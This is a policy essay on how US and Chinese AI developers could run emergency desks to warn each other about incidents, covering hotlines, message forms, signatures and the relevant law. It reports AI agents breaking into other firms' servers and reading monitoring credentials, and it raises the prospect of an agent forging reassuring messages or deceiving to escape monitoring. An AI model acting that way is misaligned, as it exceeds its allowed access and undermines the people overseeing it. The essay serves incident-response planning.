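A developer that follows both documents has presumably put someone in charge of emergencies. That person may mostly handle harmful content and ordinary security faults, which Zhang and colleagues identify as the main targets of Chinese rules. Some firms probably also have staff who understand runaway agents, since DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks.

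Permission to speak is a bigger problem. China's Company Law provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major questions, while in a private one such as Alibaba it has the looser formal task of carrying out Party policy and guiding the firm in obeying the law. That task does not give a Party secretary a veto over a message about a stolen key. But the secretary may also be a senior manager, and a duty officer is then unlikely to distinguish between instructions given in the two roles. There is very little public evidence of how these committees behave during a technical emergency.

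Regulators probably matter more at night. Officials will want to take over sooner the more severe an incident looks, so staff at a Chinese desk are likely to have the most freedom in small incidents and in the first hour of large ones. Before any incident, a Chinese developer could ask the Cyberspace Administration for standing permission to confirm that a message has arrived, exchange technical traces, and pause its own systems. If the regulator refused, the American side would at least know to use the government channel.

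### Network operators, response teams and nuclear plants

Internet operators have had a direct line between companies since 2002. One operator's mistake can divert another's traffic, and the quickest fix is often for the operator that made the mistake to correct it. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, set up a closed telephone system called INOC-DBA to connect operators' control rooms and security teams. The system eventually linked more than 2,800 of them.

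To reach a network on the INOC-DBA hotline, callers dialled the number that identified it in internet routing. This rang a group of phones, and standard extensions reached the control room, the routing staff or the security team (Upadhaya, in *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone System*). Callers did not need to know a colleague's name or time zone. Outsiders could not call in from the ordinary telephone network, and users liked that their callers were "pre-screened for clue", according to Packet Clearing House's *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone Q&A*.

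In 2015 one of its staff described the system as a quick way to reach "someone who has the authority and access to resolve a problem" (Todd, *Re: PCH.net questions and thoughts*, 2015). He was replying to Bob Evans, the chief technology officer of a network company, who said his phone had never rung. The few times Evans had called someone else, nobody had answered, so he eventually began ignoring his phone too. Evans asked other operators whether anyone at their companies could answer at midnight with the skill and access to correct a routing mistake. Another operator in the discussion kept a big red rotary telephone in his control room just for this line (Aaron, 2015).

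One operator's memory, written down ten years later, is weak evidence about 2,800 teams. But it is easy to imagine a phone at an AI company falling out of use the same way, since every unanswered call gives the caller a reason to neglect his own phone. Intermittent grant funding made things worse. Todd admitted that while his colleagues built a new version, nobody could join the old one and existing users could not make significant changes to where their calls went.

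The system lasted better in Latin America, where LACNIC's 2015 presentation *INOC-DBA* called it a shortcut to the people who can solve your problem. CERT.br's *Contact Information for Brazilian CSIRTs* still lists INOC-DBA numbers for several teams, including those of the national research network and a Rio de Janeiro academic network. A phone network for AI developers would start with perhaps a dozen companies and cost far less to maintain, but somebody would still have to pay for it in years when nothing went wrong.

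Company security response teams offer a model that depends less on one piece of equipment. Since 1990 many of them have belonged to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, alongside government and university teams. A new team normally needs the backing of existing members, and one of them visits to see how the new team works. FIRST gives its members a directory, mailing lists, conferences and common rules for handling sensitive messages, but each team answers its own emergency calls.

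The members' working hours vary. A 2022 copy of FIRST's directory entry for CERT.br, Brazil's national response team, lists its business hours as nine to six on weekdays (*Team Information*). CERT.br takes no incident reports by telephone, although it lists an INOC-DBA number. Email is perhaps good enough for most break-ins in Brazil. If desks in Beijing and San Francisco both worked nine to six, their hours would overlap by one hour in winter and not at all in summer.

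CERT.br also advises people to report an incident directly to the network concerned and copy the national team. This is a smaller-scale version of the copied call between Alibaba and OpenAI, and Brazilian operators treat it as routine. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, belongs to FIRST and helped write the country's AI safety framework, so it could be the contact for Chinese developers that have no desk of their own. However, FIRST cannot keep every such link open, and it suspended Huawei in 2019 after American export restrictions.

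Nuclear operators built their contacts across the Cold War divide. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American operators formed a national institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. The World Association of Nuclear Operators followed in May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, when about 140 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow. The chairman of Britain's largest electricity utility and the Soviet minister of atomic energy hosted the meeting. The Soviet Union had no private reactor company to send, and an American developer that proposes a contact list to Chinese firms should likewise expect to meet some officials.

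The association's staff of about 420 run regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, collect reports of operating experience and organise reviews in which experts from other operators inspect a plant. The association does not serve as an emergency desk. The first review took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992, and members made the reviews compulsory only in 2006. An engineer who has spent days inside another company's plant knows whom to ask for there. AI developers would be very unlikely to let a foreign competitor's staff into their laboratories, so their staff would have to get to know one another another way, perhaps through joint exercises between their emergency desks.

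### What a working desk needs

Keeping one person at a desk around the clock means covering 168 hours a week. At 40 hours each, that takes a little over four people, or five or six allowing for holidays and illness. Google can easily spare that many people. A smaller developer could have two people on call each week, with the second person's phone ringing if the first doesn't answer within five minutes. The two should not share an office or a flight, since whatever keeps one from answering may well stop the other.

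The desks also need a common language. English is the likely choice for a call, because many engineers in China read technical English and few in California read Chinese. A written form with the same fields in both languages would be safer than conversation, because the important entries are mostly numbers and names. Machine translation can handle the rest, but a developer should not use a model to translate a message about that model's misbehaviour.

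Proving identity is harder now than it was for the two researchers who knew each other's voices, because software can imitate a voice convincingly. INOC-DBA relied on its closed membership, and in 2006 operators argued about how much that proved. One said that getting a network number was not much of a test of competence. Vest (2006), of Packet Clearing House, replied that if so, no amount of communication would save them. A network of AI companies would be small enough for each desk to know all the others.

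A digital signature is better proof of who sent a message. Each desk creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and gives the other, the public key, to its counterparts in advance, preferably in person. The sender's software uses the secret key to calculate a code from the message. The recipient's software checks that code with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character. CERT.br publishes a signed copy of its contact details for this reason. A signature shows only that the sender held the secret key, not that the message is true.

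Constantin reports that the secrets agents read inside OpenAI in July included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. An agent with that kind of access might also find the emergency desk's secret key and send a reassuring message in the company's name. The key should therefore be kept on a small separate device, and the emergency phone should not depend on the company's network. The simplest way to check a telephone call is to hang up and call back on the number in the directory. The duty officer can start searching her own records before she has verified who contacted her, because an impostor learns nothing from the search.

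Regular tests show whether anyone still answers. ARIN, the registry of internet numbers for North America, checks the contacts in its database and marks those that do not respond. Its entry for the control room of Packet Clearing House, which set up the hotline for other organisations' control rooms, carries a note that ARIN has had no response since 9 December 2025. Someone there may have overlooked an email, and a monthly test call would catch that kind of lapse. Some tests should come at night and ask the duty officer to reach a person who can pause a test run.

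A list of named contacts will go out of date quite quickly as staff leave. Suppose a dozen developers each name one person, and each person has a 15 per cent chance of leaving within a year. The chance that all twelve are still there at the end of the year is 0.85¹², or about 14 per cent. If every company names two people, the chance that each still has at least one of them is about 76 per cent. Assigning a phone number to the post instead of the person avoids most of this problem, as long as someone removes the leaver's access and gives the phone to a successor.

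### A first message

A fixed form saves the sender from having to decide at a bad moment what to include. Alibaba's first message to OpenAI might look like this:

> Message ALI-0114-1 reports a real incident, not a test. The duty officer at Alibaba's security desk sent it at 11:10 UTC on 14 January 2027. Please call back on the number you hold for us. Since 09:40 UTC, an automated program has been using a stolen access key on 14 of our servers, and it is still active. The key ends in 7F3A, the source address is 203.0.113.25, and the job name is "eval-runner-22". One server name in our logs contains your company's name, but we do not know who runs the program. Please search for these traces and pause any job that matches. Please reply by 11:30 UTC, even if only to confirm that you are searching. You may share this message with your response team and your government. We have sent it to our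 regulator.

The reference number lets engineers and officials in both countries confirm they are discussing the same event. The final "1" marks the first message in a series, so a recipient who gets number 3 after number 1 knows that number 2 is missing. Test messages should use the same form, so the first line of a real message has to state that it is not a test.

The sender gives her post and a time in UTC. She does not give a telephone number, because an impostor would give his own and keep up the pretense when someone called it.

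Under "Seen" she reports what the logs show and whether the program is still running, since a live attack justifies waking more people than a finished one. OpenAI can look up the traces. She sends only the end of the stolen key because anyone who intercepted the whole key could use it. The two desks can exchange the rest over an encrypted connection.

The "Certainty" field separates the sender's suspicion from her evidence. Hugging Face's investigators came across a misleading program name in July, and a server name could mislead Alibaba's engineers in the same way. Because the message presents the suspicion as unconfirmed, OpenAI's duty officer can reply that she has found no match so far, without having to deny an accusation.

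Alibaba should ask for something the person on duty has the authority to do alone, and pausing a job is much easier to agree to than withdrawing a model. If Alibaba gets no reply of any kind within 20 minutes, it tries the backup number and then the government channel.

A sender could easily leave out the last line. FIRST's members label messages with a colour code, the Traffic Light Protocol, to show how widely recipients may share them. The amber label allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with its clients on a need-to-know basis, but doesn't specify whether the recipient may share the message with a government. Without explicit permission, OpenAI's duty officer would have to wake a lawyer to ask whether she may forward the message to Washington.

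## What American and Chinese law would allow a company to say

Neither American nor Chinese law forbids a company from telling a foreign competitor that a dangerous program is on its servers. Legal problems arise when the message explains how an attack works, describes an unfixed flaw, or gives details of a model. The recipient also matters, because the United States restricts what Americans may send to certain Chinese companies, and China restricts which foreigners its companies may tell about certain flaws.

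Legislators in both countries wrote these rules for other purposes, such as keeping weapons technology from rivals or preventing price fixing. Lawyers at OpenAI and Alibaba would have to work out in advance how they apply to an emergency desk, because nobody can do that while an agent is running.

### Export controls and the Entity List

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, cover technology as well as goods. Technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so an American company can export technology by explaining it to someone abroad over the telephone. If the company explains it to a foreign national in California, the regulations may treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

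A message saying that OpenAI's agent was on Alibaba's servers and that OpenAI has stopped it contains no controlled technology. An account of how the agent got past Alibaba's defences might, because since 2022 the United States has controlled some technology for software that evades a computer's protections. But the exceptions to that control suit an emergency desk quite well. They cover "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for fixing it, and reporting a flaw to the people who will resolve it.

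The regulations also do not cover information that anyone can read. A developer unsure whether it may send a warning privately could publish it instead, although attackers would then read it too.

The Commerce Department can suddenly change what counts as controlled, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter the company received on 12 June barred every foreign national, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers.

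The letter relied on a power to inform one company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet is an export, because the user receives an answer but not the weights or source code. If that is right, describing a model's behaviour in a warning should be even less likely to count as one. But the essay also discusses a theory, credited to Professor Alan Rozenshtein, that a single output could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Anthropic would therefore have to be careful about sending Alibaba a transcript in which a model had designed part of a missile.

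Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about malicious activity involving either model, and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. If criminals hijacked an agent running on Fable 5 and used it to break into Alibaba's servers, Anthropic would have to tell the U.S. government, whether or not it also called Alibaba.

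During those 18 days, the order would not have stopped Anthropic from telling Alibaba about such an agent. But Anthropic could not have let Alibaba's engineers query the model to reproduce the fault. A duty officer on a work visa in San Francisco could not have used Fable 5 to find out what had gone wrong.

The Entity List is a more lasting obstacle. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation something covered by the export regulations needs a licence. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025, and Zhipu's licence requirement covers even ordinary technology that an American could send to most other Chinese companies without a licence. Officials review the applications with a presumption of denial.

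The list does not forbid Americans to talk to Zhipu, buy from it or use its published models, which is why Hugging Face could analyse the July attack with GLM-5.2. Zhipu is also allowed to warn OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that the agent is its own and that it has stopped the test, but it would probably need a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished technical account of how the agent works. The exceptions for incident response may not help, because the information they remove from one controlled category is still covered by the regulations. Civil penalties for illegal exports do not require bad intent, so OpenAI could be fined for an honest mistake made during an emergency.

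### How FIRST came to suspend Huawei

FIRST, the forum of incident response teams, had to apply the Entity List to one of its members. The Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the list in May 2019. FIRST is incorporated in the United States, and its members exchange unpublished information about attacks and software flaws. After taking advice on the export regulations, it suspended Huawei that September. Individual members could still call Huawei's security team, but Huawei no longer received information shared through the forum.

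Commerce had allowed some security warnings. Under a temporary licence from May 2019, Americans could tell Huawei about flaws in its own equipment. When that licence ended in August 2020, Commerce made a narrower version of the permission permanent. The permission covered work that kept existing networks secure, but not warnings about flaws in other companies' products or news of attacks on them, which FIRST's members also exchange.

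FIRST presented the suspension as temporary and hoped to bring Huawei back. It is unclear from public sources whether or when FIRST restored Huawei's full membership.

Lawyers for an American-run network of AI emergency desks would probably give similar advice about Zhipu. The network could incorporate in another country, but the export regulations would still apply to anything its American members sent. It would be simpler to let Zhipu be a member and limit what Americans may send it to a few facts, such as an account name and whether an agent is still running.

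### Antitrust law and the 2026 lawsuit

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how the Act might apply when AI developers work together on safety. The concerns include sharing commercially sensitive information and agreeing to limit output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating even if they would win it.

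An ordinary emergency call is unlikely to restrain trade. OpenAI may pause its own test at Alibaba's request. The risk rises if the two companies then agree that neither will release its next model until both have fixed the same fault. That might well be the safest thing to do, but a court could see it as two competitors limiting what they sell. The duty officers should therefore discuss only the incident and leave release dates to people with a lawyer present.

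Companies have reason to fear being sued. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

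The suit is about slowing development, not about warnings, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat an emergency call. But private customers brought it, which means a developer could be sued over its contacts with competitors even if the government does not object to them.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies their best protection for sharing information about cyber threats. Its main provision, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* in the U.S. Code, lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with another company for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law". If someone sues over sharing that followed the act's rules, the court must promptly dismiss the case. The act also exempts such sharing from antitrust law, unless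 the companies use it to fix prices or exchange customer lists or future competitive plans.

The act is in force in early December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Banks, utilities and other industries want it to run until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A long renewal has stalled in the Senate, where the committee chairman, Rand Paul, insists on adding a provision about speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

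*Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) notes that the act already lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown. Under the act's expiry clause, companies keep their protection for warnings they sent while it was in force. But a desk that relies on the act needs someone to tell its duty officer when the act has lapsed, because she cannot be expected to follow the Senate calendar.

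The protection can extend to a Chinese recipient. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) confirms that the act covers sharing with foreign corporations unless they count as a "foreign power". That term includes foreign governments and any entity that they direct and control. OpenAI could argue that Alibaba, a private company with shareholders around the world, is neither. The argument would be harder to make for a state-owned developer, and even for a private company, an opposing lawyer could cite its internal Party organisation as evidence of government control. A message to the Cyberspace Administration would not be protected, though it might still be lawful.

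Most of what an emergency desk would send about a break-in seems to qualify as an indicator. The two departments' examples include network addresses, the time of the unauthorised access, how an intruder moved through a network, and what the intruder took. Before sharing an indicator, the sender must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

However, the act covers only threats to computer systems and the data on them. It would cover a warning from Anthropic to Alibaba that Qwen had started stealing passwords, but probably not a warning that a certain phrase made Qwen explain how to culture a virus, because no computer would be in danger.

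It's less certain that the act overrides export controls. The two departments state that it "plainly overrides" conflicting federal laws, which, taken literally, would let OpenAI send threat indicators even to Zhipu. But their guidance doesn't mention the Entity List and has no legal force. The act was already in force when FIRST suspended Huawei, so the forum's lawyers evidently did not think it allowed Huawei to stay. That case doesn't settle the question, because FIRST's members exchanged more than indicators. Still, a cautious lawyer would ask Commerce before relying on the act.

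Contracts also limit what a company may say. The U.S. Code preserves existing agreements between companies, so the act does not release OpenAI from any promise of confidentiality it has made to a customer. OpenAI could add an emergency exception to its standard contracts.

The act also would not let OpenAI delete its own agent from Alibaba's servers without Alibaba's written consent, and the two departments' guidance explicitly rules out "hacking back". Alibaba could give that consent in its first message, but would more likely ask OpenAI how to stop the agent and then do so itself. The act does not require a company that answers a call to do anything about it, which may reassure lawyers who fear that staffing a desk makes the company responsible for whatever it hears.

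If OpenAI also sends its warning to the American government, its protection from lawsuits depends on which agency receives it first. The act protects companies from lawsuits when they send indicators through a system that the Department of Homeland Security runs. CAISI, the testing body, is part of the Commerce Department. If OpenAI sends the warning to Homeland Security first, it can then discuss the same indicator with CAISI and remain protected. If it writes only to CAISI, it loses protection from lawsuits for that copy but keeps other protections.

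The other protections, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* provisions, require the government to withhold the indicators from public records requests and generally bar regulators from using them to take enforcement action against lawful activity. But federal agencies may use them to investigate computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. An Alibaba engineer who sends OpenAI her server logs might not want them used as evidence in an American espionage case.

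### What Chinese law restricts

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy, and forbids sending them abroad without approval. A stolen access key is unlikely to be a state secret, but Alibaba's cloud has government customers, and the name of a compromised server could reveal that a ministry uses the service. The Counter-Espionage Law is broader, because since 2023 it has covered documents and data related to national security even if nobody has classified them. A careful engineer would therefore share the attacker's address but not say whose server was attacked.

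The sample message from Alibaba to OpenAI could put Alibaba in breach of China's Data Security Law of 2021. Article 36 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without Chinese authorities' approval. The message allows OpenAI to share it with "your government", which could include the FBI. Alibaba's lawyers might prefer to name CAISI, which is not a law enforcement agency, and to require Alibaba's consent for any other use. American law partly supports such a condition, since the 2015 act requires a company that receives an indicator to follow the sender's lawful restrictions on it. But the condition would not protect OpenAI if a court ordered it to hand over the message.

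Chinese rules on exporting data are less of an obstacle than they used to be. Companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, but since March 2024 they have only had to treat data as important if officials have told them or announced that it is. The same rules exempt ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year. A list of 14 servers raises no problem under these limits, but the full access logs of a popular chatbot might.

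The strictest rule for an emergency desk concerns software flaws. In 2021 China's industry ministry, Cyberspace Administration and police ministry issued rules on security flaws in network products, including software. Article 9 forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. Alibaba may therefore tell OpenAI about a flaw in OpenAI's software, but not about an unpublished flaw in somebody else's.

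If OpenAI's agents had used the JFrog flaw against Alibaba in July, Alibaba's engineers could legally have described the flaw to JFrog but not to OpenAI or Hugging Face. Alibaba could still have given OpenAI the agents' addresses and asked it to stop the tests.

### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

The 2021 rules had been in force for less than three months when Alibaba Cloud found one of the most serious software flaws in years. The flaw was in Log4j, a free program that keeps records of what other software does and that companies around the world had built into their products. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintain it. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team wrote to tell them that an attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text.

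The volunteers began working on a fix. On 8 December Chen wrote again to urge them to hurry, because people in Chinese security chat groups were already discussing the details. The flaw became public the next day, and Apache had released a fixed version by 10 December. By then, attackers were searching the internet for vulnerable machines.

The industry ministry learned of the flaw on 9 December, fifteen days after Apache did, from another cybersecurity organisation rather than Alibaba. Later that month the *21st Century Business Herald*, a Chinese newspaper, reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

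The ministry's stated complaint was that Alibaba had not told it promptly, although accounts of the case sometimes suggest that China punished the company for helping Americans. The rules allowed Chen to write to Apache because it made the product, and the suspension carried no fine. Still, an engineer may hesitate to send the next warning if they remember only that a colleague warned an American organisation and the company then got into trouble.

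Alibaba should inform the ministry as well. The 2021 rules give the maker of an affected product two days to report a flaw, which is enough time to call OpenAI first. Alibaba could have written to the ministry on 26 November without delaying its warning to Apache.

If American companies tell Alibaba about a flaw in Qwen, the Chinese government may learn of it within two days, perhaps before Alibaba can fix it. A 2022 American government review of the Log4j affair raised concern that China's 2021 rules could give Beijing early knowledge of serious flaws. That early knowledge matters most when American models have the same weakness. Anthropic might then want to repair its own model before calling Alibaba, which would leave Alibaba's customers exposed in the meantime. It's unclear whether the rules cover jailbreaks as well as ordinary software bugs, but an American lawyer would probably assume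 they do.

### Reporting deadlines

The duty officer also has to know when she must report an incident to her own government. The Chinese Cyberspace Administration's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than the American rules.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's incident rules, for critical infrastructure | The operator | Its supervising department and the police | 1 hour |
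| China's incident rules, for other networks | The operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | The maker of the affected product | The industry ministry | 2 days |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's emergency office | 15 days |
| California's SB 53, if people are in imminent danger | Frontier developers | An appropriate public authority | 24 hours |
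| US securities rules | Companies listed in the United States that file as domestic companies | The public | 4 business days after deciding that an incident is material |

The Chinese deadlines of one and four hours apply only to incidents above a certain size, such as one that exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes losses of over 5 million yuan. The break-in on 14 servers in the sample message might be too small to count. If it did count, and Alibaba discovered it at 09:40 UTC, the company would have until 13:40 to report it. If officials treated the servers as critical infrastructure, the report would be due by 10:40, half an hour before the message to OpenAI went out. The deadlines do not require Alibaba to wait for officials to answer before it contacts OpenAI.

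The incident rules let officials reduce or waive penalties for a company that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time. This could make Alibaba more willing to admit a break-in to its own regulator, but it offers no protection for telling OpenAI.

The national emergency plan that lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes adds little to these duties. As Zhang and colleagues note, it calls for "mass monitoring and prevention", but it sets no deadline specifically for AI developers. It would probably mainly bring officials in sooner.

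California law often doesn't require developers to report an incident. Under SB 53, they must report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured no one, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the incident unless the provision on deception applied. A developer can't assume that the state will pass on a warning, because the state may never receive one.

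Securities law is easier to reconcile with an emergency call. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Google's parent company could therefore warn Alibaba on the first night and inform investors later. A separate rule against telling some investors before others covers disclosures to shareholders and market professionals, not to another company's security staff. But the people who take the call would know something that could move a share price, so both desks should forbid their staff to trade on it.

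### What a warning may contain

These rules apply differently to each part of a message and are stricter for Zhipu than for a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List.

| Content | American developer to a Chinese one | Chinese developer to an American one |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent is on your servers" | Probably lawful, even to Zhipu | Probably lawful |
| Network addresses and server names | Probably lawful, but doubtful for Zhipu if they come with technical explanations | Probably lawful unless they reveal government systems or many people's data |
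| An unpatched flaw in the recipient's own product | Probably lawful, but doubtful for Zhipu | Probably lawful if the sender also meets its duties to the ministry |
| An unpatched flaw in someone else's product | Doubtful | Barred |
| Unpublished details of a model | Doubtful, and barred for Zhipu without a licence | Doubtful |

An admission such as "our agent is on your servers" is the easiest part to send under export law, but it may be the part OpenAI's lawyers object to most. The 2015 act protects OpenAI from being sued for sending a warning but not for the break-in itself, and Alibaba could quote the message in court. The desk could reduce this risk by keeping its reply to bare facts, which it should do anyway to avoid later corrections. Refusing to confirm even that the account is OpenAI's, however, would defeat the purpose of the call.

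The addresses and server names involved in the attack don't show the recipient how to build a model. But a hurried engineer might attach a complete log, which may contain customers' names or another company's passwords, so the emergency desk needs a tool that extracts only the few relevant lines.

Information about software flaws is harder to share legally. When OpenAI reports a flaw in Qwen to Alibaba, it can rely on the exception for telling the people who will fix it. If the flaw is in JFrog's software, Alibaba is only a user, so it could block the attack on its own machines but could not fix the product. An American lawyer could defend telling Alibaba as part of responding to an incident, but might want to hear from JFrog first. Alibaba could not send OpenAI the same information until the flaw was public.

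Model details are seldom necessary in a first message, since OpenAI can usually tell a victim what its agents are looking for without describing how it trained them. If an emergency required more, such as an explanation of how a model evades monitoring, the company would come close to sharing the kind of technology that both governments want to control. China's list of restricted technology exports has included some AI techniques since 2020. It would be easier to describe an open-weight model whose developer has already published the details.

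### Licences, official guidance and safe harbours

Companies could send more if governments clarified or changed these rules. The most useful American step would probably be for Commerce to give standing permission to send incident warnings to companies on the Entity List. Commerce has already allowed similar communication with Huawei. It kept a permission for reporting certain flaws to the company, and in June 2020 it let American companies share some technology with Huawei in standards bodies.

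Commerce can also act quickly. Two weeks after it restricted Anthropic's models, it exempted a group of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Its letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, listed those organisations in an annex and also covered their foreign employees. A permission for emergency warnings could take the same form, with an annex listing the security desks at Zhipu and other developers. Without that permission, OpenAI would have to apply for a licence after an incident had begun, and the answer would almost certainly come too late.

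Opponents could object that every exception weakens the Entity List, and that a company might disguise a commercial exchange of technology as a warning. These concerns are reasonable for open-ended technical discussions but much weaker for a standard form with fields for addresses, times and account names, especially if Commerce gets a copy of every message.

Official guidance would be quicker to write than a new law. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They could say the same about AI incidents that don't involve hacking, and include an example with a Chinese company. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but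 welcomed guidance from regulators.

Agency guidance doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. The subscribers who sued in September could have done so whatever the agencies had written. Agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024 with their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These limits hardly matter for a call about a break-in, because the 2015 act already gives companies a statutory exemption while it is in force. For a call about a dangerous flaw that threatens no computer, guidance would help somewhat, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against making the call.

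A safe harbour would go further by requiring courts to dismiss lawsuits over warnings that meet conditions set by Congress. The simplest version would extend the 2015 act to dangerous AI behaviour of any kind, make the act permanent, and state whether it overrides export controls. A duty officer could then send the standard form without asking anyone what kind of emergency it was.

Companies could misuse a safe harbour. Competitors might exchange plans and claim they were discussing safety, or a developer might send a vague warning and later claim that it excused the accident. Congress could prevent most of this by protecting only the message. Alibaba could still sue over the break-in, and the existing ban on sharing prices, customer lists and competitive plans would remain. With those limits, the benefits seem to outweigh the risks, since the protected message would contain little that a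 competitor could use. The harder objection is that members of Congress would have to vote for a law that makes it easier for American companies to send information to China.

None of these American measures would protect an Alibaba engineer in Hangzhou. China's industry ministry could create an exception to Article 9 that lets Alibaba tell a foreign developer's emergency desk about a flaw in a third company's product while an attack is under way. The ministry could also confirm that it will not punish a company for calling abroad first if the company informs the ministry within two days. Chinese officials might object that foreign intelligence agencies would then learn of flaws in software that Chinese companies use. American officials have the same worry about Beijing, so each government would probably want the other to move at the same time. The officials setting up the new AI incident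 channel could exchange letters listing what companies on each side may send, starting with the addresses, times and account names that the law already seems to allow.

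## Whether a company would make the call, and be believed

Even where the law permits a warning, a company may prefer to keep quiet. If OpenAI finds one of its agents on Alibaba's servers, Alibaba suffers most of the damage. Calling Alibaba would expose OpenAI to embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. If OpenAI does call, Alibaba's duty officer has to decide how far to believe an American competitor. There is no public record of such a call between an American and a Chinese developer. The nearest evidence comes from American companies that had to decide whether to warn Chinese firms about flaws in chips, software and encryption.

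### What the caller stands to lose and gain

Managers would probably worry first about a leak. Customers and journalists could hear about the break-in before the company understood it, which would be especially damaging for a company about to sell shares. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. News that an OpenAI agent had damaged a Chinese company's servers would hurt both efforts, and the share price once the company was listed.

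The victim could also quote the message in court, and politicians could accuse the caller of helping a rival state. Chinese companies have a similar fear, since Alibaba Cloud lost its place in a government partnership after the Log4j affair. The person at the desk also has reason to hesitate, because her managers may blame her for a call that goes badly but will seldom find out about one she should have made.

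But a call may stop the agent before it does more damage, and it lets the caller explain what happened before the victim blames the company, or its government, for an attack. Staying silent is risky because victims investigate and may find the source themselves. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This was presumably easier to admit because OpenAI had disclosed the incident itself than it would have been if someone else had traced it to the company.

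These motives can keep a company silent even when a call would do far more good than harm. Suppose a call would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm by 10 percentage points. It is then worth $100 million to everyone affected, combined. If the company making the call bears only 5 per cent of the harm, the call is worth $5 million to that company. Its managers also see a 50 per cent chance that news of the call will leak, which would cost the company $20 million. The expected cost of calling is therefore $10 million, so the company stays silent. This saves it a net $5 million but deprives everyone else of protection worth $95 million.

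If a leak would cost only $4 million, the expected cost falls to $2 million and the company calls. In general, it calls when *s* × *d* × *H* > *q* × *K*, where *s* is its share of the harm, *d* is the reduction in the chance of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *q* is the chance of a leak and *K* is the cost of a leak. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain to the caller | Expected cost of a leak | Does it call? |
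|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| A leak costs $4 million | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| The chance of a leak is 20% | $5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| The caller bears 15% of the harm | $15 million | $10 million | Yes |
| There is a 30% chance that the victim traces the agent anyway, which would cost a silent company $20 million | $11 million | $10 million | Yes, narrowly |
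| The caller is the victim and bears 60% of the harm | $60 million | $10 million | Yes |

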